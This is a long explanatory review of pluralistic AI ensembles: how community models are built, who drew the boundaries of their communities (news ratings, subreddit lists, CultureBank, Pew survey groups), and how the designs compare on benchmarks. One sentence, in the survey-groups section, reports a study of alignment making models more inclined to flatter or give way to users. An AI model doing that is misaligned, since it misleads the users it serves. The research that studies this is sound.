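# Deciding which communities a pluralistic model ensemble represents and where their boundaries lie

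## How an ensemble of community models works and where the choice of communities enters

A pluralistic model ensemble is an AI system that answers contested questions using several language models instead of one. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In an ensemble, several smaller models, called community models, each produce a comment on the question. A large general model, called the main model, then writes the final answer. Developers have trained each community model further on texts, such as left-leaning newspapers or writing about the customs of one continent, that they take to represent one community. The community models in a system make up its pool.

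Someone has to choose which communities to include, and how that choice affects the answers depends on what the main model does with the community models' comments. Most later work builds on a 2024 design that responded to criticism of how companies train chatbots.

### Why one model tends to have one voice

That training usually ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and the model learns to produce answers that score highly. The scoring function does not take into account who made each comparison, so each answer gets a single score even when judges disagree because they hold different values.

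Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule under which an option earns a point whenever a voter prefers it to a rival. Suppose 55 judges in 100 rank three draft answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 55 times, for 110 points. B beats A 45 times and C 100 times, for 145. Training therefore pushes the model towards B for everyone, including the majority whose first choice was A. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected in *Position*, a roadmap for the field, that such methods treat human variation as noise when it is information.

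There is good evidence that finished models sound alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which chatbot answers they preferred, and put the same everyday requests to 21 models. They scored people's preferences and the models' answers on two scales from research on world values: traditional against secular, and security against self-expression. People's scores varied widely on both scales. Almost all the models' English answers scored as secular and self-expressive, compared with only 41% of the human scores.

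The same study also gives a reason to doubt that community models are necessary. When not asked for diverse values, the models included a traditional answer in only 15% of sets of four. When the researchers asked one model for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. So the models can express more views than they do by default, and a pool is only one way to elicit them. A pool has the further advantage that outsiders can inspect it, since each of its models is based on a particular body of texts.

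### From a community's texts to a comment

Community models came before the ensemble. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) identified committed partisans of the two main American parties on Twitter, further trained a separate model on each side's tweets, and asked both models questions from a national election survey. The models' answers were much closer to those of real partisans than the answers from several baseline methods. They questioned the two models separately and had no main model to combine them.

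*Modular Pluralism*, by Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), added the main model. They took copies of Mistral, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and fine-tuned each copy, meaning they trained it a little further, on one community's texts. Each copy is trained only to predict the text, so whatever it picks up about the community's opinions comes from how people in the collection write rather than from a supplied list. The default pool has six models, one each for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news media, and one each for the same three leanings on the discussion site Reddit.

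When a question arrives, each community model writes a comment of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The main model needs no retraining, so the method works with commercial models that outsiders can only query, and developers can fill a newly noticed gap by adding a small model instead of training a new large one. Feng and colleagues estimate that six 7-billion-parameter models add about 10% to the computation required by a 405-billion-parameter main model. By that estimate, computing power hardly limits how many communities can be included. Training text is scarcer, and they concede that collecting it for many communities could be hard.

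### One question through three modes

The main model's next step depends on the kind of pluralism the system is meant to achieve. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds, and the 2024 system has a mode for each.

A survey question put to people in Pakistan illustrates the differences. It asked whether protecting the environment should come first, even if growth slows and some jobs are lost. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints what the six default community models wrote about it. The researchers chose this example to show the advantage of their own rival method, so it is a poor guide to the ensemble's average accuracy, but it shows very clearly how the ensemble's parts work.

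Overton pluralism is the aim of presenting the range of reasonable views on a question in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. In this mode, the main model receives the question and all the comments, and in effect summarises the comments. When Feng and colleagues asked about taking down 4chan, an anonymous message board known for harassment, one of the six comments warned that closing it would drive its users somewhere more hidden, and the final answer included that warning.

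A summary of the comments on the Pakistani question would show little disagreement. Five of the six comments favor the environment. The sixth, from the right-leaning Reddit model, is a disclaimer that an AI has no country of origin, followed by a guess that Pakistanis would mostly agree. In the real survey, 39% of respondents disagreed.

The main model might supply the case for jobs unprompted, since it does add points of its own. Feng and colleagues used a second program to check which sentences of the final answers followed from which comments, and found that about a third followed from none of them. But an argument added this way comes from the same averaged source that the pool was meant to correct, not from any community's texts. Even communities that do have a model may be left out, because the same check found that only 51% of comments were reflected in the final answer.

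Steerable pluralism aims to answer faithfully from a perspective the user names. The main model reads the comments, picks the one that best reflects that perspective, and bases its answer on it. Suppose a user asks for the view of a Pakistani mill worker afraid of losing his job, and none of the six comments puts jobs first. The main model must still pick one. It may improvise from the user's request, but then the pool has contributed nothing. In tests on American survey questions, Feng and colleagues found the largest gain in accuracy for perspectives defined by political party (12.8%, against 8.9% on average). They had divided the default pool along similar lines, by political leaning.

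Distributional pluralism is the aim of giving answers in the proportions in which a stated population, the reference population, holds them. The main model now answers the question once for each comment, and each time the system records how probability spreads over the possible answers. It then takes a weighted average:

d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distribution that the main model gives after reading the comment of community i, wᵢ is that community's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Feng and colleagues suggest the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents as an example of weights, though by default they weight every community equally. For the Pakistani question the parts look like this:

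| Community model | Answer named in its comment | Completely agree | Mostly agree | Mostly disagree | Completely disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, left | Mostly agree | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| News, centre | Mostly agree | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| News, right | Completely agree | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Reddit, left | Completely agree | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Reddit, centre | Completely agree | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
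| Reddit, right | Mostly agree (a guess) | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Equal-weight average | | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Actual survey | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The average puts half the population on "mostly agree", where the survey has 30%, and almost no one on "mostly disagree". Its Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey (a measure of how much two distributions differ, where zero means identical) is 0.177. Asking the main model directly, without the pool, gave a distance of 0.169.

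Some of the distortion occurs when the main model turns a community model's comment into a distribution over answers, so a community can have a model in the pool and still not have its view represented. Only two of the six distributions peak at the answer given in the comment. The left-leaning Reddit comment's answer was "completely agree", but the main model then gave the highest probability to "completely disagree".

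### What no weighting can put back

Different weights can make the average match the survey almost exactly. Giving 73% to right-leaning Reddit, 18% to centrist news and 9% to left-leaning Reddit yields 0.30, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.16. But these weights are absurd as a statement about Pakistan, because nearly three quarters of the influence goes to a model of right-leaning users of a mostly Western website, and that model's comment began by disclaiming any country. Only someone who already had the survey could have found these weights, and nothing suggests that they would work for the next question.

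Even this trick is limited by the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The combined share of any answer therefore lies between the lowest and highest figures in its column. No choice of weights can raise "mostly disagree" above 0.29, so the pool could not have matched the Pakistani share if 40% of Pakistanis had held that view.

The central constraint on the whole design is that later weighting cannot recover a constituency that is absent from the components. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), states this in general form. A weight multiplies a distribution, and a missing community has no distribution to multiply. Because the remaining weights must still add up to 1, the missing community's influence goes to the others, and the output carries no sign of this. The other two modes have no weights, but they also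 lose the missing community, since they cannot summarise or select a comment that was never written.

Gaps in representation have to be fixed earlier, in the pool of community models. With the default six community models, Feng and colleagues brought the main model's answers 25.8% closer to survey results from the United States but only 9.3% closer to those from Nigeria. They then added a seventh model, trained on texts about either Asian or African culture. The Asian model reduced the distance by a further 5.2% on average for Japan and India, and the African model reduced it by a further 6.7% on average for Nigeria and Kenya. These gains were modest and depended on someone first noticing the gap.

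### What has followed the 2024 design

The main models in those experiments, among them Llama 2 and an early ChatGPT, are long out of date, and several teams have since tried to do without trained community models. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting a model for diverse views beat the ensemble on a set of health questions. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) kept the three modes but replaced the community models with six personas, such as a "Public Health Steward", which a language model invented for each question. On the original test of Overton pluralism, this method's answers covered 30.0% of the relevant values, against 22.2% for the ensemble when the team reran it. Feng and colleagues had reported 29.4% for the ensemble with the same main model, so the personas' advantage is 7.8 percentage points over the rerun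 but only 0.6 over the original result.

Wu and colleagues build demographic groups from public population statistics and generate several viewpoints within each. Their estimates came 8.4% to 26.4% closer to survey results than the ensemble's. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a single small model to list many perspectives and report a 19.1% relative improvement over a modular system. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, still treats the older ensemble design as part of the technical groundwork for interfaces that show users several distinct voices.

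Raw scores now give less reason to train a separate model for each community, but the newer methods still involve choosing which communities to represent, each at a different step. Wu and colleagues always divide people by age and gender and let a language model add education, religion or ethnicity where these seem relevant, so a political party can never be a group in their system. In the persona method, the choice depends on which personas the generating model produces. Fu and colleagues reward their model for matching a reference list of perspectives, which another model wrote and people then reviewed, so a view missing from that list earns no reward. A pool of community models at least has a list of members that outsiders can read.

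### The decisions behind a pool

A team building a pool that can answer the Pakistani question properly has to decide what kind of group gets a model: religious communities, parties, occupations, or people who gave similar answers to earlier surveys. It also needs an axis along which to sort them, and the American left-right axis may not be the one that divides Pakistanis on jobs and the environment. Finally, it has to choose the granularity, meaning how finely to divide the groups. One model for all industrial workers hides their disagreements, but a separate model for each trade in each province may have hardly any text to learn from.

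Each group also needs a weight, and the effect of the weights depends on how the groups were divided. Wu and Bodhwani point out that under equal weighting, splitting a view's supporters into two groups gives that view more influence. The team may also want to exclude some communities. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that hateful fringe groups could seek representation by the same route as everyone else. Members of a community may dislike what a model outputs in their name or object to having a model at all, so the team must decide whether to ask for their consent. It must also be clear who has authority over the list of communities, since every answer from the system will depend on that list.

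## Who drew the boundaries in existing systems

Every community model has a label, such as "right-leaning news", and someone, often outside the team that built the ensemble, decided which texts belonged under it. We can find out who by following the citations from the system to its dataset, then to the lists or ratings used to sort that dataset, and finally to whoever made them. For the six default communities of *Modular Pluralism*, the citations lead through two earlier papers to two companies that rate American news outlets and two researchers interested in how people perceive political ideology.

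### Where the three news communities came from

The ensemble's developers used six existing text collections. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) had compiled them for *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, to test whether politically slanted training text leads to unfair detectors of hate speech and misinformation. They wanted text that was slanted but otherwise respectable, so they used established media and filtered out hateful content. They sorted the news articles into left, centre and right using ratings from the company AllSides.

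Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already collected the articles for *POLITICS*, to train a program that recognises ideology in writing. They chose 11 American outlets for their popularity and range of ideologies, gathered pages published between January 2000 and June 2021, and kept only articles about US politics. They then discarded articles until each side had about 780,000, so that no side would dominate the training. The table gives each outlet's share of the articles under its label, calculated from their counts for this balanced set.

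| Label | Outlets and their share of the articles |
|---|---|
| Left | Huffington Post 31%, Washington Post 25%, New York Times 22%, Daily Kos 13%, CNN 8% |
| Centre | The Hill 42%, Associated Press 36%, USA Today 22% |
| Right | Fox News 42%, Washington Times 31%, Breitbart 26% |

Almost half of the left-wing text comes from two newspapers, the New York Times and the Washington Post. An American socialist who distrusts both papers shares their label here, as does a reader of Daily Kos, which Liu and colleagues place furthest to the left. The writers are also mostly professionals. A model trained on this collection learns how journalists at five outlets cover national politics, but the collection can't show whether those outlets' readers think the same way. Each outlet also has a single label for two decades of articles, even if its politics changed.

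The 2023 paper names only AllSides as the source of the labels, but Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also used a second company, Ad Fontes Media. A reader who checked only the 2023 paper would miss one of the two companies that drew the boundaries. Small omissions like this are typical when one paper borrows from another.

### How the ratings companies decide

AllSides classifies outlets as Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right or Right. In an Editorial Review, a panel of reviewers from the left, centre and right rates an outlet's content on a scale from −6 to +6, and the company takes a weighted average of their ratings. The panel can override the average only if everyone present agrees on another number. An outlet is Center if its score is between −0.99 and +0.99, Lean Left from −1.00 to −2.99, and Left at −3.00 or below. The cut-offs on the right mirror these.

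AllSides also runs a Blind Bias Survey, in which ordinary people rate articles without knowing who published them, and averages the ratings across groups of respondents. At the lowest level of analysis, one reviewer looks at an outlet and reaches a general conclusion. If an outlet has had several reviews, AllSides combines them into one overall number. In the newest method, which AllSides (2026) introduced in February, trained reviewers rate content independently instead of discussing it as a panel.

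Ad Fontes Media pays analysts to score individual articles and programmes. It had nearly 40 analysts when it published *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021). They use a scheme devised by the company's founder, Vanessa Otero, who has degrees in English and law. The document states that all the scores assume her scheme is a valid way to rate news.

These procedures are serious and more open than most of the later steps. Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, reported that two commentators praised the methods both companies publish. It also quoted an AllSides spokesperson, who called the five-point scale "inherently limited" because outlets lie along a spectrum. Reducing five classes to three makes this limitation worse. On AllSides' present scale, outlets at −1.0 and −6.0 both become "left", while outlets at −0.9 and +0.9 both become "centre".

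The ratings also change, and AllSides' *Updating Our Media Bias Ratings* describes them as "not set in stone". In December 2024 AllSides had 761 Americans rate articles, without brand names, from outlets including the Associated Press, Breitbart, the Washington Post and the Washington Times. All four are in the news collections. If one of their ratings crosses a cut-off, the collections keep the old label unless someone sorts them again.

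Ordinary Americans of different politics help AllSides rate the press, but the company asks them whether an article looks slanted, not whether it speaks for them. A conservative can correctly recognise Breitbart as right-wing and still object to a model trained on it answering as "the right".

### Reddit and its apolitical centre

For social media, Feng and colleagues took their left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits (the separate forums that make up Reddit) from lists by Qinlan Shen and Carolyn Rose, who had published a paper in 2021 on how people's experience affects their perception of political ideology. The 2023 paper credits the lists but does not reproduce them when describing its data, so anyone who wants to know which forums the "Reddit, left" model learned from has to find Shen and Rose's lists.

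For the centre, the researchers used subreddits that are not about politics. This is a reasonable neutral comparison for two slanted collections, but a very odd way to define a community. People who post about gardening or football may vote for anyone, and what they write in those forums is mostly not an opinion on a contested question, so the collection does not select for moderates. Yet the ensemble uses the resulting model as one of six political voices, and under equal weights it supplied a sixth of the answer to the Pakistani question on jobs and the environment.

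The Reddit labels also influence written answers more than the news labels do. *Modular Pluralism* found that 57.7% of the Reddit models' comments appeared in the final answers, compared with 44.7% of the news models'.

The three Reddit collections are similar in size, at roughly 800,000 to 950,000 items averaging between 35 and 50 tokens each, but they differ in age. Feng and colleagues split them at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office. About 70% of the dated left-leaning items are from after that day, compared with 56% of the dated apolitical ones. Some of the differences between these "communities" may therefore reflect what was in the news when their members were writing.

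There is fair evidence that the labels capture differences in political slant. Feng and colleagues further trained two older models on each collection and gave them the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places the respondent on a social and an economic scale, each running from −10 to +10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift they single out took a model trained on left-leaning Reddit from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, though most shifts were relatively small. These results are much weaker evidence that a model trained on one of the collections answers as any actual group of Americans would. They are no evidence about people elsewhere, and the researchers note that the test centres on Western debates.

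None of these papers reports asking any member of the six communities whether the texts or the model represented them. This check was unnecessary in the earlier work, which studied biased classifiers, but it became necessary when the labels were reused in a system that presents its parts as communities.

### Whose voices are in the continental models

The Asian and African models described earlier belong to a second pool. To build it, *Modular Pluralism* split CultureBank, a collection of statements about customs around the world, by continent and trained one model on each part.

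Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank* to make language models more aware of cultural differences, including everyday ones that encyclopedias leave out. They collected 720,000 English-language TikTok comments posted between May 2019 and August 2023 under the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock", and later applied the same procedure to Reddit. A small classifier first selected the comments about culture. For each one, a language model then recorded which cultural group it was about, what people do, to whom and in what setting. The researchers clustered similar entries, dropped clusters with fewer than five, and had another language model summarize each remaining cluster. Finally, they removed toxic or controversial material, partly by hand.

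People who write under "#cultureshock" are often describing somebody else's country. The form has a field for the group a comment is about but none for the person who wrote it. Comments agreeing that nobody tips in Japan may come from Japanese people or from American tourists, and the finished entry would look the same. One of the paper's examples describes Americans in France who are surprised by the electricity bills and the driving. Calling a model trained on this material the voice of a continent overstates what it represents, because much of what it has learned may be what visitors and emigrants notice and post in English on two platforms.

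CultureBank's entries are summaries written by a language model, so most of the members' own wording, which a community model is supposed to learn from, is lost before training begins.

Shi and colleagues let the language model name the cultural groups it found instead of giving it a fixed list. This produced 730 groups in the TikTok part and 1,850 in the Reddit part, some as specific as "Californian" or "international students". The division by continent then merged these into a handful of groups. It put Japan and India in the same group, and it has no obvious place for groups such as Asian Americans or international students.

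CultureBank was more careful about disagreement than most such collections. Each entry shows how many of the underlying comments agreed with it. Four people also checked a sample of 200 entries and found related information online for 93% of those from TikTok. They did not try to verify whether the entries were true, because personal accounts are difficult to check.

The test results suggest that the continental models help when combined with the partisan ones but are not enough on their own. With ChatGPT as the main model, the average distance from national survey results around the world was 0.316 for the American partisan pool and 0.322 for the continental pool, which was meant to represent the world. One plausible reason the continental pool did slightly worse is that the surveys mostly cover opinions, while CultureBank mostly covers habits. A mixture of the two pools did best, at 0.300,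 but it contained more models than the partisan pool, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the cultural texts.

### Thirteen groups from a survey

Someone has to decide which of people's statements define a group even in a survey, which seems to avoid many of these problems because respondents state their own age, income or party and give their own answers. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes these decisions unusually fully. It studies whether adapting a model to a group also makes the model more inclined to flatter or give way to users. Its groups come from OpinionQA, a dataset of American opinion polls by the Pew Research Center that records each respondent's background.

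They ended up with 13 groups on five axes, chosen so that each would keep enough respondents per question for its most common answer to be stable:

| Axis | Groups | What happened to the original categories |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Democrat; Republican | Independents who lean to a party count as that party; people with no lean drop out |
| Gender | Male; female | Anyone without one of these two answers drops out |
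| Education | High school or less; some college; college graduate | Six categories became three |
| Income | Low; middle; high | Five bands became three, with "high" starting at $75,000 |
| Marital status | Married or partnered; previously married; never married | Six categories became three, so widowed and divorced people share a group |

The grouping was statistical. Widowed and divorced people share a category because together they were numerous enough, not necessarily because anyone thought they see the world alike. For a pool that is supposed to show political range, the treatment of independents matters most. A voter who refuses both party labels but leans Republican counts as a Republican, and a voter who leans neither way has no model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that the "categories exclude people".

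Training removes more detail about the groups. For each question, the researchers took a group's most common answer and trained the group's model to prefer it to every other answer. If 45% of Republicans chose one option and 40% another, the model would learn to avoid the second option as a wrong answer.

The respondents only ticked options on a questionnaire, and a language model wrote the training text. It turned each question into something a user might type, then wrote short replies arguing for each option. The "Republican" model in this study was therefore trained on replies another model wrote to support the options Republicans chose. In the partisan collections, by contrast, real people wrote the text, but nobody asked them what they thought.

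The groups are coarse, but they do carry information. On questions where groups on the same axis had different most common answers, the untrained models picked a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. After the more effective of the two training methods, they picked their own group's answer 40.6% of the time, and the other groups' answers slightly less often than before. The gap was widest for party. So the boundaries correspond to differences in the data, at least for American poll questions, but a model that picks its group's answer 40.6% of the time is far from able to speak for that group.

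### Whom researchers compare their models with

These cases mix the groups from which a system takes its material with the people against whom its builders measure success. Wu and Bodhwani counted the latter, which they call the human reference. They looked at 70 papers available by 14 October 2026 and found 29 that both pursued a definite kind of pluralism and measured it against identifiable people. Some papers use more than one reference, so there are 38 assignments in total: 17 to a country or region, 14 to a subgroup, such as an age group or the supporters of a party, and 7 to an undivided population.

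The two authors warn that the figures cover only the papers their search rules found, not the whole field. Each paper was coded only once, so we don't know how far a second reader would have agreed. The lead of countries over subgroups is too small to rely on.

In this scheme, Wu and Bodhwani file *Modular Pluralism* under subgroups for its steerable mode and under countries for its distributional mode, because its developers compared its answers with those of American demographic groups and of national populations. None of the system's six tests compares a community model with the people it is named after, such as readers of left-leaning news or users of right-leaning subreddits. The good results in those tests are evidence that the pool as a whole is useful, but they don't show whether any single label in it is accurate.

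Countries are also boundaries that someone else drew first. GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international polls, appears in the survey's notes on four of the 29 papers, so the pollsters' choices about where to ask questions recur across papers. All four assignments for Overton pluralism use an undivided population, so under Wu and Bodhwani's rules, no paper tested whether an answer covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

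### A checklist for a community label

Anyone approving or judging a pool can ask the same questions about each of its labels. The answers should fit on a page, and missing answers are worth recording too.

- Who defined the label? Follow the citations until they reach a person or organisation that made a judgment, and note each point at which someone merged or renamed categories.
- For what purpose did they define it? A label made to study biased software or to help people choose a newspaper needs a fresh justification before it can stand for a community.
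- From what proxy did they work? Establish whether members wrote the texts themselves, whether outsiders wrote about them, or whether a language model wrote on their behalf.
- In which country and which years did the material originate, and has the rating or list behind it changed since?
- Who is absent from the proxy? Look for people who use another language or platform, who gave an answer that the scheme discards, or who belong to a group too small to pass a threshold.

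## Choosing the kind of group: party, nation, religion, subculture, role or shared opinion

Conservatives, Nigerians, Catholics, gamers and nurses could each have a community model, and one person could belong to all five groups. A team therefore has to choose what kind of group its community models represent before it can draw any boundaries. *Modular Pluralism* largely took its kinds of group from the text collections it reused. A better starting point is the system's purpose and whose views it claims to represent, since these rule out many options.

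### What the purpose rules out

The distributional mode has the strictest requirements for choosing groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that weighting groups by size works only if the groups cover everyone and do not overlap. Regions and age bands meet both conditions, as do parties if people who support none get a group of their own. Nurses and gamers meet neither condition, because some nurses play games and most people do not belong to either group.

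Overlap between groups does no harm in the steerable mode, because it uses one perspective at a time. Here the group has to be one that users will ask for by name, and the team needs independent evidence of how the group's members answer. Wu and Bodhwani insist on that evidence because a model given a group's label can exaggerate a stereotype, which moves its answers far from the default without bringing them closer to those of real members.

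For Overton pluralism, the team doesn't need population shares or groups with familiar names. An answer is equally good whether its argument for putting jobs first comes from a mill worker, a trade union or a party. But an answer can be padded with views that people don't hold, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage, the share of people's actual views that an answer includes, with validity, the share of the answer's views that people actually hold.

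The reference population narrows the list further. For example, dividing people by nation is of little use in a service for one hospital's patients, and a model of Democrats is of no use in a service for Pakistan. The team should also find out which groups in the population have been surveyed, because it cannot check a model of a group without that group's answers.

### Five kinds of social group

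Party is the obvious choice for American politics. Pollsters record it, partisans produce huge amounts of text, and a party takes positions on many issues, so a model trained on its supporters' writing has some basis for answering a new question. The usual mistake is to attribute all of a partisan pool's gains to party. *Modular Pluralism* reported its largest relative gain for perspectives defined by party, but that figure averages two main models. With ChatGPT alone, the political pool improved on the best rival method by 5.5 percentage points both for perspectives defined by party (from 48.5% to 54.0% accuracy) and for those defined by sex (from 53.1% to 58.6%). Party labels also transfer poorly between countries.

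International surveys cover nations better than other kinds of group. The version of GlobalOpinionQA that Wu and colleagues used has 2,088 questions and covers 131 countries, and Zhang and colleagues provide representative samples from five countries. People in one country also share laws and institutions, which matters for questions about taxes or hospitals. But a national model misleads if it expresses only one view. Wu and colleagues found that in 56.8% of country-question pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, so at least two in five people chose something other than their country's most popular answer.

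Religion crosses borders, and it can matter more than nationality for decisions about birth, illness and death. Large surveys such as OpinionQA and the World Values Survey record respondents' religion. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues first described people by age and gender alone, then added religion and ethnicity, which cut the distance from real answers by 0.199 on health questions but by only 0.023 on their full range of world survey questions. The experiment cannot separate religion from ethnicity, and the researchers do not claim that either causes the difference. A religious label is most likely to mislead when the training text comes from clergy, because the text then records what the faith teaches rather than what its members believe, and many may believe something else.

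The members of a subculture, such as the regulars of an online forum, chose to join and write to one another in their own words, which makes their posts good training text. A subculture's share of the population is almost impossible to obtain, though, because one person may post in ten forums and many readers never post. Wu and Bodhwani note that such a community may reflect shared practices, shared norms or mere self-selection, and they advise against treating it as an ordinary demographic group.

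Grouping people by role is useful when a decision affects them through the position they occupy. Patients, nurses and insurers have different stakes in a rule about hospital waiting times, whatever their politics. There is little opinion data by role, so developers tend to have a language model simulate each role. Roles also come with duties. A nurse may defend a hospital rule at work but vote against it privately, so text written at work is poor evidence of the nurse's personal views.

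### Political communities against cultural ones

*Modular Pluralism* contains a direct comparison of two kinds of group. The researchers ran their tests with the six political communities, then with the continental communities they had built from CultureBank, then with a mixture of both. These are the results with ChatGPT as the main model:

| Test | Better score | Political pool | Cultural pool | Mixed pool |
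|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant values that the answer covers | Higher | 0.290 | 0.258 | 0.378 |
| Judging a situation by a value the user names | Higher | 0.730 | 0.605 | 0.783 |
| Answering as an American social group (OpinionQA) | Lower | 0.346 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Moral dilemmas | Lower | 0.153 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| National surveys from around the world | Lower | 0.316 | 0.322 | 0.300 |

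The figures in the OpinionQA row appear to be errors of some kind, probably distances, although the paper's description of this test mentions only accuracy. An arrow on the column marks lower scores as better, and a fall from 0.299 to 0.275 counts as an improvement in a separate comparison of model sizes. ChatGPT with the political pool also reaches an accuracy of 56.4% elsewhere in the paper, so 0.346 cannot be an accuracy. If the figures are errors, replacing the political communities with cultural ones made the result 37% worse; misreading them as accuracies would make the same change look like an improvement.

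The mixed pool did almost as badly on this test, which is odd because it included political models, and in the steerable mode the main model only had to pick the right comment. Presumably it often picked a cultural model's comment. If so, adding communities to a pool can make the system worse at representing the ones already in it.

The paper also gives results for a second main model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, but they are unreliable. All five of its scores with the political pool are identical to those listed elsewhere for the 7-billion-parameter version. Another table gives the larger version's own coverage score with that pool as 0.294, which would be better than the 0.248 given for the mixed pool.

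With ChatGPT, the mixed pool did best on the other four tests, but it was also larger. *Modular Pluralism* does not state how many models the mixed pool had. *VITAL*, which reused these community models, lists five continents (Africa is not among them), so combining the two pools would give eleven models, compared with six political and five cultural ones. Adding models can raise coverage even when they are all of the same kind. When *VITAL* increased a set of role-playing models from six to ten, the share of relevant values in their comments rose from 44.2% to 49.4%. A fair comparison would test six political models against a mix of three political and three cultural ones, but *Modular Pluralism* has no such control. The only clear result is that continental communities are a poor source for answering as an American social group, which is not surprising.

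### Moving the same communities to health

Health questions are a good test of whether a pool built for one subject works in another. *VITAL* is a collection of more than 13,000 contested health situations and more than 5,000 multiple-choice questions, filtered from existing datasets. Each situation in the Overton test lists the values at stake, which for refusing a vaccination are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. An automatic checker counts how many of the listed values an answer reflects.

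The researchers compared using the political pool with adding one instruction that told the main model to reflect diverse values and perspectives. They used eight main models, each in a chat version and a base version (the model before it is trained to follow instructions). The table gives the percentage of values covered.

| Main model | Chat version, instruction | Chat version, ensemble | Base version, instruction | Base version, ensemble |
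|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.9 | 15.4 | 22.7 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 40.6 | 22.2 | 28.1 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.4 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.4 | 24.5 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0 | 14.8 | 26.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.4 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.7 | 18.3 | 23.9 | 12.6 |
| ChatGPT | 32.2 | 18.1 | 17.4 | 18.5 |

The instruction did better than the ensemble in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The researchers describe its advantage as consistent, but the ensemble did better with the base versions of Llama 3 and ChatGPT. The researchers also write that the main models beat the ensemble even with no instruction. That is wrong for the same two base models and for the chat version of Llama 3, which covered 18.9% alone and 24.5% with the ensemble.

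Answer length explains some of the gap. The checker works sentence by sentence, so, as the researchers note, a longer answer has more chances to match a value. ChatGPT's answers averaged 11.6 sentences with the instruction and 5.2 with the ensemble. The ensemble covered slightly more per sentence.

A larger loss occurs between the comments and the final answer. Together, the six political models' comments covered 47.8% of the listed values, but no main model's final answer in the ensemble covered more than about 25%. Choosing a better kind of community would not prevent that loss. However, some views were already missing from the comments. For a question about a person who wants to donate a kidney but has only one, none of the six models' comments included religious beliefs, while the instructed model's output did.

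Switching to the cultural pool made little difference to coverage, which rose from 15.2% to 17.6% with Llama 2 7B, from 23.8% to 25.1% with Llama 3 8B, and hardly at all with Gemma. The ensemble looked better at matching a distribution. On moral dilemmas about health, it came closer to the target than every rival method for four of the eight chat models. On this evidence, a team that only wants a wide-ranging health answer has little reason to train models of political or continental communities.

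### When a model invents the groups

Zhong and colleagues use six personas in place of community models. Each persona has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. For instance, the "Public Health Steward" is a utilitarian who represents public health systems. DeepSeek-R1, a large model, writes a new set of personas for every situation, and a smaller model then writes a comment as each one.

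On the original Overton test, the personas clearly beat the rerun of the ensemble but not its published score. The health results also look stronger than they are, because the comparison leaves out the plain instruction. The instruction's scores in *VITAL* are higher than the personas' on four of the seven main models, including ChatGPT (32.2% against 21.1%). The personas' best score was 44.3%, with Qwen2.5 7B. That model scored 32.4% with no persona and 38.0% with one, so almost half of the improvement required no plurality.

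With this method, the model that writes the personas, DeepSeek-R1, also chooses the groups. When the situation was refusing a COVID-19 vaccine for purely political reasons, the personas represented utilitarian, libertarian, communitarian, duty-based and care-based ethics. These are positions in moral philosophy, and few people who refuse a vaccine would describe themselves in these terms. If the model omits a view, no persona will express it. Nobody can check whether a persona such as the Public Health Steward is accurate either, because it doesn't correspond to a real group of people who could be asked.

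That may be acceptable for an Overton answer, provided people check that the views in it are real, but it is a weak basis for claims about how many people hold each view. Zhong and colleagues do report a smaller distance from the target distributions than the ensemble's, 0.38 against 0.56. However, the ensemble's published distances with the same main model were below 0.3, so the rerun that produced the 0.56 may not be a fair comparison.

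### Starting from groups or from opinions

These experiments reflect an older disagreement about whether to start from social groups and ask what each one thinks, or start from people's opinions and see which groups emerge.

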